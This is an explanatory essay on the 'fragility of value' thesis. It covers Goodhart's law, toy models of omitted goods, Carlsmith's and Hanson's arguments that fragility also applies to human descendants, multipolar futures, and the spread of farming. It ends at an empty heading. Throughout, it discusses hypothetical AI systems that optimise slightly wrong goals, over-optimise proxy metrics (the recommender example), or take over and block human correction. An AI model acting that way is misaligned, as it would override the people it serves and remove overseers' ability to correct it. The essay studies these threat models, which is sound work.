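# The fragility of value beyond AI alignment: other ways civilisation could lose what matters, and what follows for priorities

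## What it means for value to be fragile

The fragility of value is the claim that a long-run future steered by slightly wrong values could turn out to be worth almost nothing. Such a future might be rich, stable and busy for billions of years and still contain nothing that anyone alive today would care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was among the first to warn that advanced AI could endanger humanity, made the claim in January 2009 in the blog essay *Value is Fragile*. People have mostly cited it as a reason to worry about AI, because it suggests that a powerful machine with nearly the right goals might do no better than one with absurd goals. But the claim concerns goals and outcomes in general, so it may also apply to governments, economic competition and humanity's descendants.

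The harm done by a wrong goal depends largely on how hard someone pursues it. To optimise is to search through options for the one that scores highest by some standard. Extreme optimisation means pursuing a goal so hard, over so many options, that whatever the goal omits gets sacrificed. A shopkeeper with slightly odd priorities does little harm, but the same priorities could do far more if someone applied them without limit to everything within reach.

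### Yudkowsky's claim

Yudkowsky argues that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it inherits, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals. He would be happy for the future to be unlike the present, and thinks a good one would look like a galactic civilisation of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand. If the inheritance fails, he predicts a dull future. His stock example is a universe filled with paperclips by a machine that always takes whichever action yields the most of them.

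Yudkowsky supports the thesis by imagining minds that have almost all of human value but lack one piece. A mind with no boredom finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time. A mind that cares how life feels, but not whether the feelings correspond to anything real, settles for the sense of having made a discovery or helped a friend when neither the discovery nor the friend exists. Without the value people place on conscious experience, the result could be an unconscious optimiser that makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He admits that he does not know whether this last case is possible.

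Yudkowsky asserts more than he proves in the essay. He writes that a full defence would draw on three-quarters of his earlier posts, and he sketches only a little of it. The most developed part is about boredom. He argues that an efficient agent would seek novelty because it is useful, but only a limited amount. It would explore until further search was no longer worthwhile, then keep using the best option it had found. Humans keep seeking novelty past that point because evolution turned a useful habit into something they want for its own sake.

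He also writes that some pieces could go missing without ruining the future, but that losing any one of several others would be enough to ruin it. In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value, and adds that humans might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just those few. This view is milder than the slogan suggests, because it makes value fragile to the loss of a few qualities but fairly tolerant of many other losses.

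Fragility is different from complexity, though the two are easy to confuse. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky defines complexity as the amount of information an AI's preferences would have to contain for it to act acceptably without further human guidance. Fragility is how much value is lost when some of that information is wrong. A four-digit padlock code contains very little information, but one wrong digit leaves the lock shut. An encyclopaedia contains far more, and it remains useful with a page torn out. Human values could likewise be extremely complex and still survive a good deal of error, so an argument that they are complex does not establish that they are fragile.

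### How two similar goals come apart

The nearest thing to a general argument for fragility comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of goal-directed agents, discusses four ways this happens. The mildest is "regressional" Goodhart, which occurs whenever a measure tracks a goal imperfectly. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets players who are, on average, worse than their height suggested, but ordinary statistics can correct for this. "Extremal" Goodhart occurs when a hard search for high scores on the measure leads to options outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. It is harder to anticipate, because cases within that range give little indication of what happens beyond it.

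Suppose one planner wants people to enjoy themselves and another wants people to enjoy themselves in varied ways. They will rank nearly all of an ordinary person's options for next week alike, because ordinary people tire of whatever they repeat, and so the most enjoyable week is also a varied one. An observer who saw only these choices could not tell the two planners apart.

The options could also include new drugs, brain surgery and minds built from scratch, including some that never tire of anything. Enjoyment depended on variety because of how human brains work, and in this wider set it no longer has to. Any mind that spends effort on variety gives up a little enjoyment, so a planner who wants only enjoyment and searches the whole set for the maximum will choose one experience on repeat. The two planners had agreed about every week they discussed, but the other planner finds very little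 of what she wanted in this result.

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith states the general form of the argument in terms of probability. Once scores on a slightly wrong goal no longer correlate with scores on the right one, the best guess about the value of the outcome that scores highest on the wrong goal is the average over all possible outcomes. That average is low, because a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth little to anybody. Carlsmith does not consider the argument airtight, since someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. He also observes that nothing in the argument, as stated, limits it to machines.

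Whether pushing a measure too far harms the true goal depends partly on how badly the measure can err. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that which version holds depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, or how probable very large errors are. Long tails make the strong version more likely. Intuitively, when huge errors are common enough, the options with the best scores get them mostly through error.

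### A budget with one good missing

The fragility of value also depends on how good things combine. Suppose a planner has a budget of 100 units to spread over ten equally important goods, such as friendship, freedom and knowledge. The best plan gives each good 10 units. If the planner forgets one good and splits the budget evenly among the other nine, each of those gets about 11.1 units and the forgotten one gets nothing.

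If the value of the whole is the geometric mean of the ten amounts (the tenth root of their product), it falls from 10 to 0, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If the value is instead the sum of the square roots of the amounts, so that each good has diminishing returns, it falls from 31.6 to 30.0, a loss of about 5%. The planner, the mistake and the budget are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the rule for combining the goods.

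The table also includes a harsher rule, under which the whole is worth only as much as its scarcest part, and a case in which the forgotten good still gets one unit by accident.

| Value of the whole | Ten goods at 10 each | Forgotten good gets 1, the others 11 each | Forgotten good gets 0, the others 11.1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of square roots | 31.6 | 30.8 | 30.0 |
| Geometric mean | 10 | 8.7 | 0 |
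| Scarcest good | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The middle column matters as much as the last, because under the geometric mean a single stray unit of the forgotten good preserves 87% of the value. To push the total down to 1, a tenth of its maximum, the planner would have to cut the forgotten good to roughly four ten-billionths of a unit. So under this rule, catastrophe requires both that goods multiply and that the planner remove almost every trace of what the plan left out. If the scarcest good sets the value, ordinary neglect of one good is enough to cause catastrophe.

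Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gives the simplest reason to think a planner would be that thorough. A decent world uses up resources, and most goals are better served by using those resources for something else. One reply is that things nobody aims at can still appear in bulk, as carbon dioxide does in a modern economy. It appears in the discussion underneath *On the fragility of values*, a short essay with a toy model much like the bottom row of the table. The counter-reply is that such by-products are a tiny share of all the things that could exist, so a forgotten good is unlikely to be among them.

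*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the same situation formally. A person cares about several features of the world, a robot receives a goal that mentions only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. The paper proves that if the process settles down, every unmentioned feature ends at its lowest possible level. It notes that this outcome may not be bad. The loss can grow without limit only if two further conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one neglected feature must be able to fall far enough. In the square-root example, the forgotten good cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 5%. If the good could turn into a harm with no floor, as leisure might turn into forced labour, adding the goods up would no longer limit the loss.

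Their example is a service that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they include only revenue and engagement in the system's goal because the others are hard to measure. In the simulation, total value rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Optimising for each of the other pairs tested also ended in a net loss.

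A more recent result asks how much a designer would need to spell out in order to be safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider a very capable agent that judges its actions purely by their outcomes, and derive a minimum amount of information about the true goal that the agent's goal must carry:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ p

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. *D* measures the gap between acceptable performance and what the agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary goal. The expression divides by *p* because a single safe outcome may be out of reach, so the designer has to list roughly 1/*p* alternatives.

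How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If acceptable performance is 0.5 on the paper's scale, an arbitrary goal yields about 0.001, and *p* is one in a million, then the minimum is about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which any designer could supply. Marklund and his co-authors have much larger figures in mind. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they imagine that describing one outcome would take terabytes and that there would be millions or billions of outcomes to describe.

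The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one future is good provides no evidence about similar futures. A second version allows clusters of outcomes with the same value, but still treats the clusters as unrelated. Human values are surely more orderly than that, and how fragile value is depends largely on how much more orderly they are. The paper's results about how intensely an agent pursues its goal are less disputed. Under the paper's conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and an imperfect goal can improve on the status quo when the agent pursues it with limited intensity.

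### Fragile values and diverging values

Carlsmith's later work restates fragility as a relation between any two agents, rather than between a goal and a flawed copy of it, so the question can be asked about people as well as machines. He relies on "values on reflection", meaning what a person or group would endorse after long, well-informed thought. His definitions are roughly as follows.

- **Value fragility:** if two agents have slightly different values on reflection, then by default a future that someone optimises very intensely for one agent's values will be quite low in value by the other's.
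- **Extremely non-convergent reflection:** if two agents start with slightly different preferences and convictions, the values they reach on reflection will also differ at least somewhat.
- **Real-world divergence:** if two agents start with slightly different preferences and convictions, then by default a future that someone optimises very intensely for what one of them would endorse on reflection will be quite low in value by the lights of the other.

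Real-world divergence follows from value fragility and extremely non-convergent reflection together, but neither implies the other, as the ten goods show. Suppose people start with different lists of what matters but all arrive at the same ten goods after enough reflection. If the goods multiply, value is fragile, since leaving one off the list would ruin the future. But because reflection converges, this fragility never causes trouble between them. Now suppose reflection permanently leaves some people with nine goods and others with ten, and value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of each good. Reflection fails to converge, but this hardly matters, because the people with ten goods would find the others' ideal future 95% as good as their own.

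Carlsmith points out that if "slightly different" is a symmetric relation, then fragility is symmetric too, and an AI with slightly wrong values should dislike a human future about as much as humans would dislike the AI's. The ten-goods example suggests caution about this symmetry, because an omission hurts the side that cares about what is omitted. Under the geometric mean, the planner with ten goods gets nothing from the nine-good plan, but the planner with nine goods would lose only a tenth of the possible value in a world built on ten.

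Whether optimisation must be extreme for value to be lost is less settled than the definitions suggest. Even a paperclip maker that optimised weakly would produce little that people value, but its goal is far from human values to begin with. A fairer test is an AI that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest but slightly misunderstands each word. It would probably behave much as intended in familiar situations, and its misunderstandings would matter only if it searched hard through unusual options. It is also unclear whether powerful agents will optimise that hard, since an agent could have preferences and plenty of power without trying to satisfy those preferences as fully as possible.

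### How small is a small error?

Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, doubts that every error is fatal, however small. She observes that in the usual examples, someone writes down a list of values and leaves out an entire item. Yudkowsky has at times made a stronger claim. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if someone had an exact description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the result would fall off rapidly. Deleting boredom altogether is weak evidence for that, because a deletion is a large and unusual mutation. Grace also thinks the examples assume a sudden takeover by one system whose values never change afterwards. If AI gains influence gradually and people keep modifying it, the outcome depends on whether they correct errors faster than its influence grows.

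John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the slogan "any distance from the true values loses everything" oversimplifies the argument, because nobody has defined distance. Two descriptions that seem almost identical to a person may be far apart in a neural network's representation of the world, and two that seem very different may be close together. Many mathematically simple measures of distance do make value fragile, but he argued that nobody knows which measure is the relevant one.

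*On the fragility of values* illustrates how much the type of error matters. Suppose true value is the smallest of a hundred components. Deleting one component, autonomy, looks like a 1% change. But a world that maximises the smallest of the remaining 99 will probably score zero on true value, so by the paper's results the two measures are far apart. Now suppose we keep all hundred components and add an error that always lies between 0 and 1. However powerful it is, an agent that maximises the sum can never end up more than one unit below the true optimum, because the error can offset at most one unit of lost value.

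An error that stays small across every possible outcome is therefore harmless however intense the optimisation, provided that one unit is a trivial amount of value. The dangerous errors look small when written down, or in all the cases anyone has checked, but are enormous for other outcomes.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought that machines might learn the right notion of distance from examples. He argued that simple hand-written rules for recognising images or speech would also be fragile, yet machine learning copes with both tasks. Wentworth answered that a system can predict images very well without sorting them as humans do, and that nobody knows how to check whether its concept of value matches the human one. They differed partly because Shah was forecasting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted a guarantee in advance. One can find Shah's forecast plausible and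 still agree with Wentworth that no one has verified it.

### Sensitivity to a disturbance

Turner thinks much of this debate went astray because the question was incomplete. He defines fragility as how much the value of the outcome changes in response to a certain kind of disturbance, given a starting point and some dynamics. The dynamics are the rules by which one state of the world leads to the next, including who holds power, how hard they optimise and whether anyone can correct them. People who agree completely about human values may therefore disagree about fragility. Those who expect a single all-powerful maximiser will call value fragile, while those who expect many modest systems under continued human supervision will call it robust.

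He concludes that fragility depends on whether the things that steer the future, whether or not they are AI, have purposes sufficiently tied to what people value. For example, he suggests that the algorithms that recommend posts and videos would have done less damage in a society that already managed the effects of such systems well. The disturbance would have been the same, but the society would have been less sensitive to it because people would have handed over less of their attention and control. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's compatible result is that, in their model, an incomplete goal can yield steady improvement if the person revises it often enough, the robot wastes nothing, and the world does not change faster than the person can react.

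Wentworth objected to including the dynamics in the definition. He wanted a single answer about fragility to apply to many scenarios, with the choice of distance measure accounting for what is specific to each. In the end the two largely agreed to ask which distortions of a value function leave its best outcomes, within the limits of what is attainable, nearly as good as before.

Three further terms describe where disturbances come from and whether they last. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that, in the standard case, designers define the system's objective poorly or incompletely, much as an employer may set incentives that lead an employee to act against the employer's interests. Value drift is any change over time in what a population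 or its successors value, whether or not AI is involved, and it may be good, bad or neutral. Lock-in is a state of affairs so entrenched that it lasts for a very long time or forever. Grace's race between error and correction continues as long as a society can notice its mistakes and act on them. Lock-in ends that race and leaves any remaining errors in place.

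## Does the argument apply to human descendants as well as to AI?

Carlsmith's definitions can be used to compare any two agents, so they cover a person and her great-grandchildren as well as a person and a machine. The argument is easiest to follow from the point of view of one person, here called Anna.

1. If someone optimises the future extremely hard for values that differ slightly from Anna's values on reflection, she would find the result almost worthless.
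2. Other people alive today, and later generations even more, differ from Anna at least slightly in what they would endorse on reflection.
3. Someone other than Anna will optimise the future that hard, even if no AI system ever pursues goals of its own.
4. So Anna may find a human-run future almost worthless too.

The first premise is that value is fragile, the second is that reflection would not make people's values fully converge, and the third is a forecast. Anyone who thinks fragility is a reason to fear AI but not people has to explain which premise fails when the agents are human.

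### Other people as paperclip makers

In *An even deeper atheism*, published in January 2024, Carlsmith looks for a step in the argument that would exempt humans and finds none. By "deep atheism" he means refusing to assume that nature, or intelligence alone, will produce good values. The deeper version extends this mistrust to other people. Humans have similar bodies, genes and ways of thinking, but nobody has shown that these similarities are enough to protect them from extremal Goodhart.

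Some human disagreements look large enough for the argument to apply. Carlsmith has friends whose values permit two of Yudkowsky's ruined futures, the one without boredom and the one without contact with reality. If their values would still permit these after reflection, they are in effect paperclip makers relative to Yudkowsky. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often think alike and belong to the same online communities. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a stretch of track and then split towards opposite ends of the map.

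Reflection might not bring the lines back together. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect an AI's goals to start out muddled and to settle unpredictably as the AI resolves the conflicts between them. Failed predictions push a mind with false beliefs back towards the truth, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nothing comparable pushes a mind back towards good values. Carlsmith observes that human minds are muddled too and would also lack this correction.

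The reasoning has no obvious stopping point. If small differences in values are fatal, Anna should trust only her own values. But these will shift a little when she reads a book or falls in love, so she should not trust her future self either, and the only safe ruler is Anna as she is now. Carlsmith does not believe this, and he thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maker would. He uses the regress to show where the premises lead without qualification.

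A reader's comment beneath the essay uses the regress to try to refute the argument. If every powerful newcomer with different values makes Anna worse off, then ordinary population growth does too, yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion just to have a larger share of the power. This is a good objection to treating every difference in values as a threat. It is a weaker objection to the first premise, because the newcomers in the example trade with Anna, live under the same laws, and don't get to optimise the whole world.

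### Hanson's charge that the argument proves too much

The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. In 2012 he commented on *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned about advanced AI. He quoted their description of machines that outdo humans in science, manufacturing and strategy, and replaced "machines" with "descendants". He thought the worry still applied, because it came from faster change. When change accelerates, people live long enough to meet younger, more powerful generations whose values they dislike. A reply published alongside the comment objects that someone could call a nuclear weapon a descendant too, and that Hanson still needs to show that AI resembles descendants in the ways that matter.

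In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), Hanson argues that humans are culturally very plastic, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace may rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He infers that our descendants will soon hold very different values with or without AI, and that some of them may come into conflict with older people who are still alive.

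The sharpest case that the argument also applies to human descendants is Hanson's (2025) *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson reads the book as making two main claims. The first is that knowing how evolution or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in new conditions. For example, nobody studying early humans would have predicted ice cream or sex with contraception. The second is that joyful or valuable states of mind are rare among all possible ones, so an arbitrary process is unlikely to produce them. Hanson replies that these claims "prove way too much", because selection will also shape any changed descendants, who by the same logic would lack joy and kill anyone weaker.

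The argument that Hanson attributes to the book differs from Carlsmith's, although both reach the same conclusion. Carlsmith starts with values that are almost right and relies on extreme optimisation to make the small error fatal. In the argument Hanson describes, new values could be almost anything, and almost all the possibilities are bad. Hanson doubts this argument because he suspects that joy is common, that past selection makes later wants partly predictable, and that people could keep responding to unwelcome behaviour long after AI first appears.

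His second doubt led to an exchange when someone reposted the review in January 2026. Falk Lieder, a commenter, argued that the taste for ice cream was predictable, because evolution gave animals simple, imprecise detectors for useful things such as sugar, and these respond to anything similar enough. Erich Grunewald answered that this explains sweets but not poetry, chess or monasteries. Together the examples suggest we can predict that a mind will come to want things beyond what its desires originally served, but not what those things will be. Both men were discussing human wants, so any remaining unpredictability is a concern for human descendants as well as AI.

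A comment on the original post of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* offers a stronger defence of the book. Most ways of joining pieces of iron do not make a good engine, but that does not mean every change to an engine ruins it. Engineers who understand the engine can improve it, while random changes to the blueprint will eventually stop it working. On this view, fragility is no objection to carefully chosen change, so Hanson's charge fails for descendants whom well-meaning people raise deliberately, though it succeeds for those whose values nobody chose. Hanson thinks values went unchosen for most of history, since he believes argument influences them only weakly compared with changing circumstances. If he is right, the commenter has reason to worry about human futures by the logic of the engine analogy.

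### One conditional, two conclusions

Carlsmith and Hanson both support the claim that if fragility makes a future under slightly misaligned AI nearly worthless, it threatens human-run futures too. Someone confident in fragility can validly conclude that human descendants are also a danger. It is just as valid to start from confidence that human descendants would do reasonably well, and conclude that value is less fragile than Yudkowsky claims or that nobody will optimise as hard as the argument assumes.

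A made-up example shows how these beliefs constrain each other. Suppose Anna gives the three premises probabilities of 80%, 95% and 80%, and treats them as independent. She must then give a nearly worthless human-run future a probability of at least about 61%. If she thinks that probability is no higher than 10%, and keeps her figures for the second and third premises, her probability for fragility can be at most about 13%. She could also say that human differences are too small to trigger fragility while an AI's are large enough, but that further claim needs its own support.

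In the essay before *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith supposes that future humans would drift until they were like paperclip makers from the point of view of people today. Anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to influence their values, just as with AI. Hanson objects to this conclusion. In 2012 he called a thorough attempt to control descendants' values "value totalitarianism", though he allowed that it belonged among the options. He often points out that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix their values for them. Carlsmith answers that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have, and that beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be too. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad of the change after full reflection. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery is wrong, history corrected an error by his own standards. If he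 would have remained horrified, the Greek example is a poor reason to be relaxed about the future.

There are many positions between controlling future values completely and accepting whatever they become. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI*, a reply to a magazine piece by Hanson, points out that one can welcome some change in a society's values and still think it terrible if people came to believe that torture was good. Carlsmith likewise wants to allow for moral progress that people today would endorse on reflection.

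History gives some support to the more relaxed view. *Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, paraphrases Hanson's debates with others on this point. In Lantz's account, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks AI will probably destroy everything of value, said he would be mostly fine with a galactic civilisation run on the values of China in 2000 BC. He also expected an average ancient Greek to find much to like in the modern world after the initial shock. Hanson replied with a list of things the Greek might hate, such as neglected gods, disrespect for elders and promiscuity.

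Even if Mowshowitz is right, the evidence covers a fairly narrow range of conditions. Every society in history had limited power over nature and none over human biology, whereas the first premise concerns what happens when those limits are gone. Past societies could all have been tolerable to one another even if their ideal futures were not. Mowshowitz's judgement about a whole galaxy goes beyond historical conditions, but it is an intuition about a case nobody has observed.

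### Are people similar enough?

Most people who reject applying the argument to human descendants appeal to human nature. When Hanson asked his readers in 2023, most said they worried far more about unaligned AI than unaligned humans, because the humans must still share more of the readers' values. He complained that they could say little about why this must be so.

Katja Grace gave one of the better explanations in her conversation with Hanson. As Lantz reports it, she suggested that customs and strategies change a great deal while a core, such as wanting to experience happiness, changes little. In her view, AI could have any values, whereas human values are anchored in particular biological bodies. Hanson answered that ancient people cared much less about happiness than people do now, and that anthropology mainly shows how much human values can vary. He also doubted that people know which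 of their goals are basic. For example, someone may not know whether they want profit in order to be liked or the reverse.

Grace seems right about the range of possible values. A mind built from scratch need not feel hunger, affection or boredom, whereas every human culture so far has had to work with people who do. But biology protects values only while descendants keep roughly the same biology. Shared biology also leaves open Carlsmith's central question of how much similarity is enough. His friends have ordinary human brains, yet they disagree with Yudkowsky about whether repetition would spoil paradise.

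Anyone who thinks the fragility argument applies to AI but not to human descendants has to hold that the future can stay good despite differences in values as large as those between humans, but not despite the larger ones expected between humans and machines. That view is coherent, and Yudkowsky's milder remarks even suggest it, since nearly all humans have the few qualities he thinks matter most. But the slogan about slightly wrong values would then no longer describe the theory. An AI whose values fell within the human range would also be safe, and how often training achieves that would be an empirical question.

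If people would converge on the same values after reflection, there would be less reason to worry about human descendants, even if people's present values differ widely. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody in this debate has defended, and adds that it matters who will bother to reflect at all. The abolition of slavery offers some historical evidence on whether people converge, though that evidence is contested. Convergence supports treating AI differently from human descendants if it depends on features that only human minds share, but it should reassure people about AI as well if any careful thinker would reach the same values.

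Another claim is that human wants are harder to reshape than an AI's. Hanson sees much less difference, because culture already shapes people thoroughly. Pliability can also help, since a system that is easy to train is easier to train well. Hanson expects commercial pressure to produce AI that fits into human roles and shares many human attitudes. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the behaviour that the economy rewards to the values underneath it. The same gap exists for children, whom adults also reward for behaviour, but children share adults' biology, which makes their underlying values less likely to be entirely alien.

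### Speed, and who does the correcting

One objection is that AI could change the world in years, while culture usually takes generations to change. Hanson replies that cultural change may also speed up greatly, and that it should be measured by how much happens to the people living through it rather than by clock time. He has a point about the long-run value of the future, because a society that drifts slowly for ten thousand years can end up as far from where it started as one that changes overnight.

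Speed matters to people alive now. Hanson's list of differences between a sudden AI takeover and ordinary change covers what minds are made of, the pace, and the chance that a lone AI would ignore the property rights of obsolete humans. A commenter on *AI fear is mostly fear of future* pointed out that the list does not include everyone's death as a separate item. Someone can think that drifting descendants and an AI that kills everyone are equally bad for the distant future and still have a strong reason to fear the AI more. Hanson replies that nobody should be too sure that powerful human descendants would spare older generations.

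Speed also matters because fast change leaves less time to correct mistakes. If change is slow, perhaps each generation can repair the previous one's mistakes. This hope is why Hanson doubts that all influence must come early, including influence over AI. Maarten Boudry, quoted by a commenter on Hanson's review, compares AI systems to dogs because humans decide which ones to develop and release. As long as that remains true, the people making corrections are outside the system and still have roughly their old values.

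Cultural change lacks such an outsider. By the time a society has stopped caring about something, the people with the power to bring it back no longer miss it. They can correct a change they see as a mistake, but not one that has also altered what they count as a mistake. In this respect, gradual drift among humans may be harder to correct than a gradual problem with AI. A society that kept its habits of criticism while its opinions changed would be an exception, because it could still rediscover what it had lost. It would need something like the "metamorals" that Yudkowsky wanted the future to inherit.

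### Wants that modest resources satisfy

Most people want health, company, interesting work and some security for their families. Providing these would take a tiny fraction of the resources of a civilisation spread over many galaxies. A human ruler might therefore satisfy those wants and leave the rest of the universe to others, or devote it to more impartial ideals. Carlsmith regards this too as a convenient hypothesis. He also asks why developers could not give an AI values that can likewise be satisfied with limited resources. A single unlimited ambition, such as having the most descendants, could keep using resources long after every other want had been met.

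Whether this helps depends on Anna's values as well as the ruler's. Suppose she receives a millionth of all resources and the ruler uses the rest for something she finds pointless. If that millionth gives her 99% of what she cares about, the future is 99% as good as it could be by her standards. If she thinks that twice as many flourishing lives are twice as good, the future is only a millionth as good as it could be. She has reason to call value fragile only in the second case, even though the resources are divided the same way in both.

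The ruler must also choose to give Anna her share. Carlsmith argues elsewhere that a little niceness, or some concern for how things go by other people's standards, could easily make the fragility claim false when wants are modest. A ruler who cared about Anna even slightly could satisfy her by giving up very little. Humans often have some concern of this kind, which counts in their favour, although plenty of rulers have neglected subjects they could have helped with almost no sacrifice.

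### Many powers in place of one

So far the third premise has suggested a single ruler. People have always lived alongside others with different values, and Carlsmith notes that because of checks and balances, they haven't had to find out what each neighbour would do as an all-powerful dictator. He suggests that alignment may be as much about the balance of power as about values. But dividing power does not guarantee that any agent with good values will get a share. For example, a universe divided among makers of staples, thumb tacks and paperclips would be more varied than one full of paperclips, but hardly better for Anna.

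Carlsmith later made this worry more precise under the name multipolar value fragility. This is the claim that if a large group of agents jointly optimise the future very hard, and their values on reflection all differ at least slightly from Anna's, the result will by default be very low in value for her. One could defend the claim by supposing that sophisticated agents would bargain until they acted like a single agent with a blend of their goals, or that they would divide up the universe and each optimise their own part. Carlsmith treats neither assumption as certain.

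Carlsmith notes that many people expect a world of many powers to be much safer, and he considers why it might be. One of the powers might happen to share Anna's values, but an exact match is unlikely, and it would avoid the claim rather than refute it. Rivals might also stop each agent from getting the last few per cent of what it wants, which could be where the damage happens. Carlsmith cannot think of a convincing example, and he points out that any agent's best result depends on its options, with or without rivals. People also hope that agents with different aims who constantly deal with one another will produce something healthier than any would alone. He thinks this deserves study, but he does not see why the result should be better by Anna's standards. He has found no good argument that a world of many powers would be much safer, but he has not disproved it.

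In one case based on the ten goods, having many powers would help. Suppose ten rulers each control 10 units of the 100-unit budget, and each forgets a different one of Anna's ten goods. Every ruler puts about 1.1 units into each of the nine goods he remembers. Each good then receives 10 units in total from nine rulers, which is what Anna would have chosen. None of the rulers shares her values, but she loses nothing if only the totals matter.

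The rescue fails if all ten powers neglect the same good. It also fails if the goods have to occur together in the same lives, because then no region has the full set and every region scores zero under the geometric mean. So the number of powers matters less than whether they make different mistakes and whether what one supplies can make up for what another neglects. Ten governments that share one global culture might give Anna little more protection than one government would.

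Competition between many powers can also push the world in a direction that none of them wants. If the groups that grow fastest keep displacing the rest, the future will contain more and more of whatever helped them grow. The third premise could then hold in effect without anyone trying to optimise anything.

### What a route without AI would need

Differences in values are very common, and most do no lasting harm. Without an AI pursuing its own goals, such a difference could lead to the loss of nearly everything that matters only if three conditions held at once.

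1. **A source of change.** Something must move people's values away from what people today would endorse on reflection, or hand power to those whose values are already far from it.
2. **A force that amplifies it.** Something must carry the difference beyond familiar conditions, where slightly different values still recommend much the same choices. A ruler with enormous power could do this, as could competition that rewards the same trait for many generations.
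3. **A failure of correction.** People must fail to notice the loss, stop caring about it, or lose the power to reverse it.

In the usual story about AI, imperfect training causes the change, superhuman ability amplifies it, and a takeover prevents correction. Many everyday cases lack at least one of these elements. Fashions in clothing change constantly, but nothing amplifies them enough to reshape the world. A speculative bubble amplifies a mistaken belief about prices, but eventually the losses force investors to notice. Once a country has settled which side of the road people drive on, the choice is very hard to change, but almost nothing of value depends on it.

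A route that lacks one of the three can still do great harm, since wars and famines are terrible even when no values are permanently lost. The three can also share a cause. For example, technology that lets a ruler impose his aims on everyone may also let him silence anyone who would object.

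## The spread of farming and competition that nobody chose

For most of their history, humans lived by hunting and gathering. Roughly twelve thousand years ago, people in several parts of the world began to farm, a change archaeologists call the Neolithic transition. Over the following millennia, farming replaced foraging almost everywhere, and many of the people who lived through this may have been worse off as a result. The spread of farming is probably the clearest historical case of competition changing how nearly everyone lived without anyone intending it.

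### How farming spread

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi suggests that farming spread through competition for territory. Farming yields more food than foraging on the same land, so farming societies could support more people. When growing populations fought over land, the farmers tended to win, and the foragers moved away, died or took up farming. Assadi presents this only as a plausible reading of the genetic evidence.

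Suppose a valley can feed either 100 foragers or 500 farmers, and a poor diet makes each farmer only half as strong in a fight as a forager. Together, the farmers are still two and a half times as strong as the foragers. A band of foragers who foresee this may start farming to survive. Once the valley holds 500 people, they can't easily go back, because foraging would feed only 100 of them. This is true even if they all dislike the change and their values haven't shifted.

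Biologists measure fitness by surviving descendants, and fitness can rise while health falls. Assadi writes that early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than foragers, citing reviews by the anthropologists Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert. The geographer Jared Diamond called adopting farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi thinks "mistake" is the wrong word because nobody chose this path for humanity.

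It is hard to judge people's health from their bones. Many diseases mark the skeleton only if the patient lives long enough for the bone to react, so an unmarked skeleton may belong to someone who died quickly, and more marked skeletons may mean that more people survived. Adult height partly reflects childhood nutrition but also depends on ancestry, and incoming farmers often had different ancestors from the foragers they displaced.

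The ages of the dead can mislead too. In a stable population where half of all children die at 2 and everyone else dies at 50, the average age at death in the cemetery is 26. If the population grows by 1% a year, the average falls to about 20 with no change in anyone's chances of survival, because the children who die each year come from larger generations than the adults who die that year. A cemetery full of younger people may therefore be a sign of high birth rates rather than worse health. High birth rates would also have helped farmers to outnumber foragers.

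Assadi's argument doesn't depend on settling this dispute. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview, he accepts that farming may have been the better life. In that case, a process that nobody chose would have happened to produce something people would have wanted. But Stone Age foragers had no way to decide together, so they would have become farmers whether or not farming was good for them.

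### Has humanity ever controlled its future?

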